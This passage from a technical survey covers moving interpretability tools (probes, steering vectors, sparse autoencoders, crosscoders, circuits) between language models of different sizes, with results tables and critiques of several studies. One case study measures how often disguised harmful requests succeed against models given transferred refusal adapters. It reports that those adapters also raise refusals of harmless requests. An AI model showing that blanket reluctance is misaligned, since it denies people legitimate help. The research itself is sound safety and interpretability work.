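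In Gemma, the plain difference for truthfulness has an AUC of only 0.60 as a probe, compared with 0.97 for the corrected one, but adding the plain difference still steers the model.

Sadeghi and Becker compare each transferred probe with a native one, built directly in the target model. The transferred probe's score is the share of the native probe's AUC above chance (0.5) that it keeps. If the native probe has an AUC of 0.96 and the transferred one 0.90, the score is 0.40/0.46, or 87%. A steering vector's score is its effect divided by the effect of the target model's own vector. Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each vector so that all of them changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. Otherwise a vector could score well just because it was stronger.

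Across 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts each), transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. The table shows the truthfulness results under both laws.

| Move | Probe, probe law | Probe, steering law | Steering, steering law | Steering, probe law |
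|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

Using the wrong law makes little difference between some models. A researcher who used the probe law to move a steering vector from Llama to Qwen would get 0.61 instead of 0.64 and might never notice the mistake. But probes moved into Gemma by the steering law perform barely better than chance, and steering vectors moved out of Gemma by the probe law have no effect.

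As a further control, Sadeghi and Becker replaced the ridge maps with a pure rotation, for which the two laws are the same. The rotation transferred probes about as well as the ridge maps in 10 of the 12 cases, but it did clearly worse with sentiment probes transferred to Gemma.

### How firm the gap between probes and steering is

Sadeghi and Becker fixed a rule for classifying the 12 cases before they ran the experiment. They counted a vector as shared between the models if the ratio was at least 0.8, and as not shared if it was below 0.5. Nine cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio falls between the two thresholds. In one case the models share the probe but not the steering vector, and in two they share both. Sadeghi and Becker therefore report the gap as a tendency in three models.

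The probe figures also overstate how well the probes transfer, because the native probes are near the maximum AUC. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.97 means that the classes lie 2.66 standard deviations apart. A probe that loses a third of this separation still has an AUC of 0.895, or 84% of the original above-chance performance. The transferred probes keep 65% to 79% of the native probes' separation, and by this measure steering is behind in nine cases instead of 11.

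The maps may cause some of the steering loss. Their R² is 0.48 to 0.70 on new neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about the two concepts, so they may not have learned the relevant directions. Maps fitted on more suitable text might recover some of the lost effect.

The 12 cases also aren't independent, since Gemma is the source or the target in eight of them. Some support comes from a third concept that Sadeghi and Becker tested, whether a model can answer a factual question, for which the native probes are further from the ceiling. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of above-chance AUC, and steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of their effect. The probes did better in all six pairs, even when measured by separation.

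### A well-fitting map can still move a vector badly

A map's fit doesn't predict which vectors will work. The maps into Gemma have the highest R² on neutral text, 0.69 and 0.70, but truthfulness vectors keep the least of their effect there, 44% and 53%. Cosine similarity doesn't predict it either. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma have cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, no closer than vectors built from shuffled labels, but they still have 72% and 70% of its effect.

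*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports the opposite failure. Its map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M reaches an R² of about 0.88, but inserting the smaller model's translated activations into the larger model does not help it answer questions that take several steps. The experiment transfers whole activations rather than single vectors. A researcher therefore has to run a transferred vector in the target model, next to a native one, to know whether it works.

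### Pythia probes and Gemma language vectors

Chen and colleagues moved vectors between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used the layers that their SVCCA search had paired, layer 3 with layer 4 for Pythia and layer 20 with layer 33 for Gemma. They trained the maps that carry vectors in each direction together on web text, with a penalty for failing to undo each other.

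For probing, they trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and applied it to Pythia-160M activations that they had mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight classification datasets, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained directly on Pythia-160M. They also tested probes that read only a few sparse autoencoder features (learned directions, many of which respond to one recognisable concept). Without retraining, these probes beat ones that read random features on most datasets, but they did poorly at recognising programming languages and natural languages. Retraining the classifier on the same transferred features made it as accurate as a native Pythia-160M probe, so the features had transferred well enough and only the classifier's weights were wrong for the new model. Both models are tiny, and one is only about twice the size of the other.

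For steering, they built vectors that make a model answer in another language. Each vector is the mean activation on tokens of that language minus the mean activation on English tokens, computed from translated parliamentary speeches. They moved these vectors between the two Gemma models by the steering law. They took the steering strength from the target model, setting each activation's component along the vector to its average in that model on text in the intended language. The table gives the percentage of responses in the intended language over 163 prompts that don't ask for a particular language.

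| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Mean of 20 languages | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The German vector keeps almost all of its effect in both transfers, while the Czech vector loses its effect in both. Chen and colleagues find that vectors for languages more common in web text transfer better. This is expected of a map trained on mostly English text, because a direction that separates Czech from English hardly affects the training error.

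The French row shows a problem with the native baseline. The 2B model's vector makes the 9B model answer in French 69% of the time, but the 9B model's own vector does so only 9% of the time. The 9B model's own vectors fail for nine languages, all of which work at least moderately well in the 2B model. These nine are consecutive when sorted by language code, from French to Romanian, which looks more like a fault in one batch of runs than a fact about the languages. Without those nine, vectors moved from the 9B model to the 2B model keep 52% of the native effect on average, and vectors moved the other way keep 34%.

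Chen and colleagues also moved vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of the two models, but these transferred less well. They suspect this is because they computed the vectors at the last token of a chat prompt. Nearby tokens belong to the chat template, which doesn't occur in the web text they used to train the maps.

### Steering a 9B model from layer 20 of a 2B model

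Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map connects the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They test this by steering Gemma-2-9B with vectors from Gemma-2-2B. They write that they chose layers at similar relative depth, but their list of training runs pairs layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 20 of the 9B model, at relative depths of 0.77 and 0.48. The proportional rule would give layer 32 of the 9B model, next to the layer 33 that Chen and colleagues used.

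They also depart from the steering law by adding the map's offset to the transferred vector. In the example above, if B's third neuron had an offset of 4, the vector for more positive text would become (1, 0, 5) instead of (1, 0, 1). Every transferred vector gets the same extra 4, whatever concept it stands for, and the offset dominates more when the original vector is smaller.

Bello and colleagues' broadest test uses 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes. For each set, they correlate the 9B model's answers under the transferred vector with its answers under its own vector. The mean correlations run from 0.73 to 0.98. These are weak evidence of transfer, because both sets of answers come from the same model on the same questions, and the correlation would be perfect even if neither vector had any effect. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much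 of the correlation comes from the questions, but they don't report one. Their tests on refusals are better evidence, because they scored the responses directly and found that transferred vectors did about as well as native ones.

They also fitted a map from the 2B model's sparse autoencoder features instead of its activations. It gave stronger steering for the three features they tried, which made the model write in capitals, mention dogs or write in French.

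Their regression between the two models' autoencoders also doesn't support a linear relationship. They regressed the feature vectors of one autoencoder on those of the other and took the small error, a norm of 114, as strong evidence of such a relationship. If each of the 16,384 feature vectors has length 1, as is usual, the whole matrix has norm 128, so the regression leaves 79% of the squared norm unexplained. Regressing on the same number of unrelated columns, 3,584, would leave about 78%.

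Oozeer and colleagues studied the same question in 2025. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear map, fitted it on the data they had used to build the steering vectors, and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. Fitting on such data lets a map learn the relevant directions, but it gives less reason to expect the map to work for other concepts.

### One direction in models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

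*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. It shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by suppressing unneeded checks. The method starts with two models trained on Qwen3-1.7B, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt and edited the descriptions to predict an ordinary next step. The steering direction is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals. VERS adds this direction at paragraph breaks while the model reasons.

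Vitenko used the steering law to transfer the direction to three larger models, with ridge maps fitted on about 46,700 token positions in web documents and reasoning traces. Vitenko matched layers by relative depth, about 70% of the way through each model. The steering strength is a multiple of the current activation's length, tuned separately for each model. The table gives results on 400 mathematics questions.

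| Model | Layer | Strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone don't explain the saving. The transferred direction also saved more than a difference-of-means vector built in the larger model, which saved 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model. But those two vectors differ in both the method used to build them and the model they were built in. With the method held the same, a difference-of-means vector moved from the 1.7B model to the 8B model saved 22.0%, about four fifths of what the 8B model's own vector saved.

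The larger models answer almost all of these 400 questions correctly, which makes harm from steering hard to detect. On 128 competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 7.0 points in the source model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger ones, so the loss of accuracy transferred along with the direction's benefit.

The best steering strength for the 235B model was twice that for the 8B and 30B models, and at a strength of 2 the 235B model ran into the token limit in 39% of its attempts. Sadeghi and Becker had to use strengths ten times smaller for Gemma, whose activations at the chosen layer have a norm of about 40,000, compared with about 10 for Llama and 40 for Qwen. A strength copied from the source model is therefore at best a starting point for a search in the target model.

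Vitenko also tested whether the describing and rebuilding models, trained on the 1.7B model, could work on the larger models through the maps, and found that they worked only partly. The rebuilt activations explain 63% of the variance for the 1.7B model, but 33% for the 8B model and 39% for the 30B model. Mapping the larger models' activations down and back up without describing them explains 58% and 69%, so part of the loss comes from putting the activations into words.

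The descriptions also contain little that is specific to the larger model. Describing the 1.7B model's activation on the same text and mapping the result to the larger model rebuilds its activation almost as well, at 32% and 37%. The descriptions only weakly reflect differences in how likely the two models are to start doubting, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19.

### Moving a small adapter with both laws at once

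Wang and colleagues use Command-V to move a small trained adapter, which changes an activation h by adding

$$W_2^\top(W_1h+a)$$

Here W₁ reads eight numbers from the activation, a is a constant, and W₂ writes a correction back. To use the adapter in another model, Command-V maps the recipient's activation into the donor, applies the adapter, and maps the correction back. The result is

$$M\,W_2^\top(W_1N\,h_B+a)$$

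The probe law maps each row of W₁ to the recipient model, and the steering law maps each row of W₂. An adapter can therefore fail to transfer because it reads the recipient incorrectly or because it writes in the wrong direction, and the final behaviour isn't enough to tell which.

In one case study, Wang and colleagues trained adapters that make a model refuse harmful requests disguised in imaginary scenarios. They put an adapter at every other layer and matched layers by relative depth, rounding down. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28, so matching by relative depth and matching by layer number differ by at most four layers. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that succeeded and the number of refusals among 221 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

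| Model | Harmful: no adapter | Harmful: own adapter | Harmful: moved adapter | Harmless refused: none / own / moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (adapter from 3B) | 36.9% | 28.6% | 20.4% | 3 / 5 / 10 |
| 3B (adapter from 8B) | 31.3% | 12.2% | 16.4% | 7 / 19 / 32 |

The adapter from the small model protected the 8B model better than the 8B model's own adapter did, so a transferred tool can sometimes outperform a native one. But the transferred adapters also caused the most refusals of harmless requests in both models. Some of the improvement on harmful requests may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer, a cruder behaviour than the donor learned.

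### Moving up compared with moving down

A linear map from a narrow layer to a wider one can only produce vectors in part of the wider space. Gemma-2-2B has activations of 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B has activations of 3,584, so vectors mapped from the 2B model to the 9B model lie in a subspace with at most 64% of the larger model's dimensions. If part of the best steering vector lies outside that subspace, the map cannot supply that part. A map from the larger model to the smaller one can cover every direction in the smaller space, though it may still predict them badly.

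Chen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they stitched models together, using their trained maps to run the early layers of one model into the late layers of another. Feeding the output of Gemma-2-9B's early layers into Gemma-2-2B's late layers gave a next-token loss 8% higher than the 2B model's alone. The reverse, from the 2B model into the 9B model, gave a loss 39% higher than the 9B model's and also higher than the 2B model's. The gap was in the same direction but smaller for Pythia (17% and 27%) and GPT-2 (9% and 11%).

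The language vectors fit this pattern. Vectors moved down to the 2B model did better than vectors moved up to the 9B model in 15 of the 20 languages, tied in four and did worse only for German. The formatting vectors were also weakest when moved up. In Command-V, however, the moved adapters cut successful harmful requests by similar amounts in both directions, 45% going up and 48% going down, though its two models are somewhat closer in width, with activations of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers.

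For probes, the two laws suggest the opposite pattern. Moving a probe to a larger model uses the downward map, which is the easier of the two, while moving it to a smaller model uses the upward map. Chen and colleagues moved Pythia probes up in size with little loss, as this predicts, but they don't report moving any down. One pair of models of clearly different width would be enough to test the prediction, by moving probes and steering vectors in both directions and comparing them with ones built directly on the target model.

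## Carrying dictionary features and circuits to a model of another size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions picked from a learned set of thousands, whereas a probe or steering vector is a single direction. Researchers call the SAE's directions dictionary features, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as month names. Good SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so it would help to reuse a small model's dictionary in a larger model, or at least to know which features the two models share.

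Researchers have tried using a connector to transfer the weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from one model to the other, pairing the features of two separately trained SAEs, and training one dictionary on both models. Each method usually starts from two layers already matched, and if that match is wrong, a feature can seem to be missing from the other model.

### Moving an SAE's weights

An SAE for model A has an encoder, which sets how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions:

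$$f=\sigma(Eh_A+e),\qquad \hat h_A=Df+d$$

Here f holds the feature activations and σ sets most of them to zero. Each row of E is the direction a feature reads, and each column of D is the direction it writes.

To use this SAE in a larger model B, Chen and colleagues map B's activation down to A, apply the SAE and map the result back up. With the maps from the two transfer laws, h_B ≈ Mh_A + b and h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, these steps collapse into a single SAE on B:

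$$E'=EN,\quad e'=Ec+e,\quad D'=MD,\quad d'=Md+b$$

Each row of E follows the probe law, and each column of D follows the steering law. The offset c matters more here than for a probe, because omitting it changes which features are active.

In the earlier example, A has two neurons and B has three. Suppose a feature in A reads (1, 0), has a bias of −0.5 and writes (1, 0). In B it reads (½, −1, ½), keeps its bias because the offsets are zero, and writes (1, 0, 1). The long positive text has activation (1, 3) in A and (4, 3, 4) in B, so the feature's activation is 0.5 in both models.

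Like the map that carries steering vectors from a smaller model to a larger one, the transferred SAE can use only as many dimensions as A has. Chen and colleagues say this rank limit partly explains the transferred SAEs' weak results. The table shows the share of variance that each SAE leaves unexplained and how much the next-token loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. The round-trip column shows the loss added by mapping B's activation down to A's size and back up with no SAE in between.

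| Models | Unexplained, SAE on A | Unexplained, moved to B | Added loss, SAE on A | Added loss, round trip only | Added loss, moved to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The rise from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma is between two models with the same SAE. It doesn't measure the gap to an SAE trained on the 9B model, which would need a separate row in the table.

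The rank limit can't explain most of the damage in GPT-2 and Pythia, because the round trip passes through the same narrow space and adds little loss. For Gemma, the losses from the SAE and the round trip add up to 0.80, close to the transferred SAE's 0.85. For GPT-2 they add up to 0.12, an eighth of the transferred SAE's loss. The gap may come from how Chen and colleagues train the maps, with a penalty when the upward map fails to undo the downward one. The maps can avoid that penalty even if the vector in the middle doesn't look like a typical activation of the small model, and the small model's SAE was trained only on typical ones.

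### Using the transferred SAE as a starting point

Chen and colleagues improved the transferred weights by continuing to train them on the larger model. On Pythia-160M, an SAE started from the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% fewer floating-point operations than one started from random weights. This count includes the connector, which takes about 1% of the compute of a full SAE run. The features also rotated less during training than randomly initialised ones, which suggests that many of them started near their final directions.

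The saving depends on already having the small model's SAE. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, training that SAE takes about two thirds as much compute as training the larger one, so building it only to speed up the larger run would use more compute than it saves. A lab that wants dictionaries for both models would save roughly 18% to 30% of the total compute. For small dictionaries, the connector takes more compute than it saves. In the fitted curves of error against compute, error falls slightly more slowly from the transferred start, so the advantage shrinks during training.

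### Structural and semantic features

To see which features transfer to a model of another size, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the structure and changing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a feature structural if it was active on all six versions, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic otherwise, such as a feature for food.

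Chen and colleagues scored each feature by its attribution, which is its activation multiplied by how much its direction raises the output score of the actual next token. They correlated the attribution of the original feature in the small model with that of the transferred feature in the large one. For GPT-2, structural features transferred more evenly than semantic features, which split into a group that transferred very well and a group that barely transferred. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific concepts.

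That reading fits the language vectors, where German transferred and Czech didn't. But the test sorts features partly by how often they are active, so it will classify a feature that is active on nearly every sentence as structural, whatever the feature represents. Frequent features also have more weight in the connector's training error. Frequency alone could therefore produce some of the difference.

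Some features with known functions kept them when transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two of these features write mostly into directions that have almost no effect on which token the model predicts, and they did so in both models. Another makes a later attention head attend more to the first token, which in effect switches the head off, and it did the same to a head in the larger model. In GPT-2 medium it also had the opposite effect, reducing attention to that token, which Chen and colleagues found somewhat mysterious.

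### Pairing features that are active on the same tokens

If both models already have SAEs, no weights need to move. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, set out an early version of the method:

1. Run the same tokens through both models and record every feature's activation on each token.
2. For each feature of one SAE, find the feature of the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
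3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose strongest tokens have no word in common.
4. Drop pairs in which several features chose the same partner.
5. Line up the decoder directions of the remaining pairs and score how similarly the two sets are arranged, for instance with SVCCA.

Many-to-one pairs arise because every feature gets a best partner, whether or not a true counterpart exists. Suppose one SAE has a feature for each of the twelve months and the other has a single feature for month names. All twelve choose the same partner. If the months are equally common, each correlation is about

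$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}}\approx 0.29$$

which is well above the 0.1 that Lan and colleagues require. The match is real but coarse. Unequal dictionaries force further collisions. In the comparison of two Llama models, one SAE has 65,536 features and the other 32,768, so if the search starts from the larger SAE, at most half of its features can have a partner to themselves. Removing many-to-one pairs raised the scores slightly. For someone who wants to carry one feature across, these pairs are still informative, since they show that the target model's SAE divides the concept more or less finely.

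Filtering typically leaves about 20% of the pairs. The remaining pairs between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B have an SVCCA score of 0.70. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairing of the same features, which gave 0.009. The baseline has to use the same number of features as the real comparison, because small sets score higher by chance. For 228 features about time in two Pythia models, the real pairs score 0.59 and the shuffled pairs 0.05. For 24 features about emotions, the scores are 0.83 and 0.15.

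Passing this test is weak evidence that two layers correspond, because almost every layer of Pythia-70M passes against almost every layer of Pythia-160M, apart from each model's first layer. The scores are more informative. The middle layers of the small model (2 and 3) are most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one, near equal relative depth. But the filters run separately for each pair of layers, so two cells in the same row may be based on different features.

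A feature can also lack a counterpart because the SAEs differ, not the models. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70M that differed only in their random seed, and matching layers had an average SVCCA of 0.376. These SAEs had seen about 1% as much text as the better ones used elsewhere in the study, so 0.376 is a pessimistic estimate of the highest score to expect between different models. Before concluding that a larger model lacks a feature, a researcher should check how often the same search fails between two SAEs of the source model.

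*Towards Universality* (2024) matches features without first choosing a layer. It compares Pythia with Mamba, a language model without attention, using 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. For each Pythia feature, it takes the highest correlation with any of Mamba's roughly 590,000 features. This lets each feature match in a different layer, but it also makes accidental matches more likely for rare features. Two features that are each active on a handful of the million tokens can correlate strongly by coincidence.

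Few later studies cover a wide range of model sizes. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained SAEs on four diffusion language models, which write by refining all positions of a text at once. Features of a 124-million-parameter model and a model 56 times larger had a mean cosine similarity of 0.23 and a maximum of 0.54. Two models with the same size, architecture and data but different loss functions reached only 0.08. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than architecture. Only one of the reported pairs differs in its loss, so this only hints that a large gap in size needn't be the main obstacle.

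### One dictionary trained on both models

A crosscoder is an SAE with an encoder and a decoder for each model. On every token, it combines the two encodings into one set of feature activations and rebuilds both models' activations from that set. A feature then has one activation and two directions, d^A and d^B, so there is nothing to pair afterwards. The relative length of the two directions shows where the feature belongs:

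$$R=\frac{\lVert d^A\rVert}{\lVert d^A\rVert+\lVert d^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 0 or 1 means that only one does.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3-8B model retrained by DeepSeek. They trained crosscoders on activations from the middle layers of both models in each comparison, using 100 million token pairs. They first had to align the tokens because the models split text differently.

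The training objective favours shared features. The crosscoder can use only 200 active features per token on average, and each one can reduce the error in both models at once. Suppose a shared concept would remove one unit of error from each model, while a concept found only in Llama would remove 1.5 units from Llama. With room for one more feature, the crosscoder would learn the shared concept, because that removes 2 units of error in total. An SAE trained on Llama alone would learn the Llama-only concept instead. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's tests on synthetic data with known concepts, every version of the crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

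Their remedy is to reserve some features for each model and fix those features' directions in the other model at zero. In the synthetic tests, this found more of the exclusive concepts but also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. On the real models, it found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 most Llama-specific features had a mean R of 0.89, so their directions in Qwen were about an eighth as long as in Llama.

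Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether features were exclusive to one model by transferring them with a separate linear map, steering both models with them, and having a language model rate how similar the results were. The features that the crosscoder had reserved for one model failed to transfer more often, as they should. But neither the crosscoder nor this check distinguishes a feature that Qwen lacks from one that Qwen forms at another depth. In Sudakov and colleagues' experiments, probes for wrong answers worked best near the middle of Llama models and about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 models. Pairing the middle layers of the two models could make such a concept look exclusive to Llama.

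Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, avoided the depth problem by training both models themselves, with five layers each. One is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, and the other is a dense model. Their crosscoder, which reads the third layer of each model, found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

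These labels are loose, because their formula counts a feature as specific to one model once its direction in the other is less than 60% as long. Chaudhari and colleagues also report that an ordinary crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their two directions were nearly at right angles, and they conclude that the objective overstates what the models share. The right angles are weak evidence for this, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, and even a feature that both share would usually point in unrelated directions.

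The same problem affects their fix, which forces some shared features to use the same direction in both models. This makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, which start from the same coordinates. The lack of shared coordinates here may also be why they needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7, after the 0.1 to 0.2 that earlier work recommended for fine-tuned pairs failed.

### When one layer's features are spread over several

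If the deeper model takes more steps to do the same work, the features of one shallow layer may appear at different depths. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give this a precise form for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, or from softplus units, a smooth version of the same. A depth warp assigns each layer a of the shallower network A a window of layers in the deeper network B. The alignment score for layer a is

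$$\frac{1}{d_a}\max_{\pi}\#\left\{j:\ z^B_{\pi(j)}=\alpha_j\,z^A_{a,j}\ \text{on every input}\right\}$$

where d_a is the width of the layer, z is a unit's value before its nonlinearity, α_j is a constant and π gives each unit j its own partner anywhere in the window. Suppose a layer has four units, and two of them have partners in layer 5 of B, one in layer 6 and one in layer 7. The score over the window is 1, but the best single layer gets only 0.5. A researcher who compared layer 5 alone would conclude that half the units had no counterpart.

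The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU unit leaves a crease in the network's function where it switches on. Linear maps can't create or remove creases, so a network that computes the same function must have the same creases. Yamins and Nayebi prove that every counted unit has a single partner in the window under four conditions:

- One affine map carries A's activations to B's at the start of the stretch of layers, another does so at the end, and both stretches compute exactly the same function through these maps.
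- The task makes use of each unit's nonlinearity, and no unit duplicates another.
- The window contains every unit of B that reproduces a crease of a unit in layer a.
- No unit of A is split, meaning that several units of B each reproduce a different piece of its crease.

A split differs from the spreading in the example, where each unit has one partner but the partners sit at different depths. In a split, the counterpart in B is a group of units rather than any single unit. Yamins and Nayebi show that splits are infinitely rare among possible networks if a further condition on the parameters holds. They accept that training doesn't choose networks uniformly, and that architectures with tied branches could produce splits by design.

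The equality at the end of the stretch is the hardest condition to meet, because people train deeper models hoping they will compute something more. The theorem also doesn't cover SAE features of the residual stream. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that units inside the MLP blocks (the feed-forward part of each layer) and attention heads can have matching counterparts, but individual coordinates of the residual stream don't.

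The residual stream also causes a kind of spreading that the theorem doesn't cover. Whatever block 5 writes stays in the stream until a later block changes it, so SAEs trained at layers 5, 6 and 7 may each contain a copy of the same feature. Three good matches in consecutive layers are therefore probably one feature carried forward. If the three match on different tokens, and only their sum tracks the source feature, then the source feature is closer to being split among them.

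### Circuits in Pythia models of different sizes

A circuit is the set of parts, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and the connections between them that a model needs for a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, they estimated how much each connection contributes and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

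They looked most closely at indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Pythia models above 160 million parameters do this in three steps. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

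Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads that perform one step of the algorithm and divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling every head that could feed the same point. The ratio was generally above 50% in all the sizes they tested, from 160 million parameters up, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. So the algorithm recurs across sizes, with small differences. The final circuit of Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads, while those of the larger models do. Larger models also tend to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and the number of circuit parts ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks.

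This comparison covers which types of head take part and how much each step matters. It doesn't test whether the heads sit at the same relative depth in models of each size, so it can't support the proportional rule. All the models also come from one family trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow several algorithms.

Follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the recurrence of head types, without comparing their depths:

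- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies copying in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. It extracts circuits from inputs with common and rare tokens, and in both models nearly all the induction heads belong to the part that these circuits share.
- *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that heads attending to the previous token emerge at about the same point of training in every random seed of Pythia-14M.
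- *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models of about one billion parameters from different families. It points to a 2023 test of whether findings from small models carry over to the much larger Chinchilla, which found that the same task relies on different specific parts there.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks within each model and finds that MLP blocks make up the vast majority of the components the tasks share, while attention heads are mostly task-specific. Circuits in two models could therefore have MLP blocks at matching depths simply because those blocks appear in circuits for almost every task. Agreement between attention heads is better evidence that a particular circuit has carried over.

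### What a layer match leaves open about heads

Layer similarity compares activations in the residual stream, and each activation is the sum of what the earlier heads and blocks wrote. If one head writes (1, 0) in model A and two heads each write (0.5, 0) in model B, the activations are identical and so is every similarity score. Shuffling the heads within a layer also leaves the scores unchanged. A perfect layer match therefore narrows the search to a layer, but it doesn't identify a head in that layer or show whether one head or several perform the function.

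*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared heads layer by layer across models that differ only in their random starting weights. The residual stream was comparatively stable, but the heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and deeper models diverged more at mid depth. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads also mattered more to the model's function than neighbouring heads. The finding that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) makes heads more stable is at least consistent with Yamins and Nayebi's theory, which predicts matching heads when networks contain nothing redundant.

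A head's function can also move between layers as a single model trains. Tigges and colleagues found that the main successor head in Pythia-160M, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as days of the week, lost this behaviour late in training. That head was in layer 5, counting from 0. At the same point, a head in layer 11, the last layer, began to show the behaviour more strongly. The model's performance stayed stable even though the function had moved by half the network's depth. The same type of head can also have different effects in different models. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance on the name task in GPT-2 small, where the circuit was first described, but help in Pythia.

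Connections between heads add a constraint that single features don't have. A head can only use the output of heads in earlier layers, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. Suppose a head in layer 20 of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B feeds a head in layer 21. The relative-depth rule maps both to layer 12 of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the connection can't exist. Moving a circuit to a shallower model therefore requires matching connected heads to different layers in the right order. Moving it to a deeper model preserves the order but leaves room for new heads between the two, so the connection has to be disabled in the larger model to test whether the first head still feeds the second directly.

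## How exact the match must be and how to check it

Matching methods often disagree by a layer or two. Researchers judge whether such a gap matters by building the same tool at many layers of one model and scoring each version.

### Probes tolerate a mismatch better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of 0.44 before their experiments and then checked it with a sweep over ten depths. They built and used every tool in the same model at the same layer, so the sweep shows how wide the range of good layers is, without any error from mapping between models. In all three models, the probe at the chosen layer had an AUC within 0.004 of the best layer's, averaged over three concepts.

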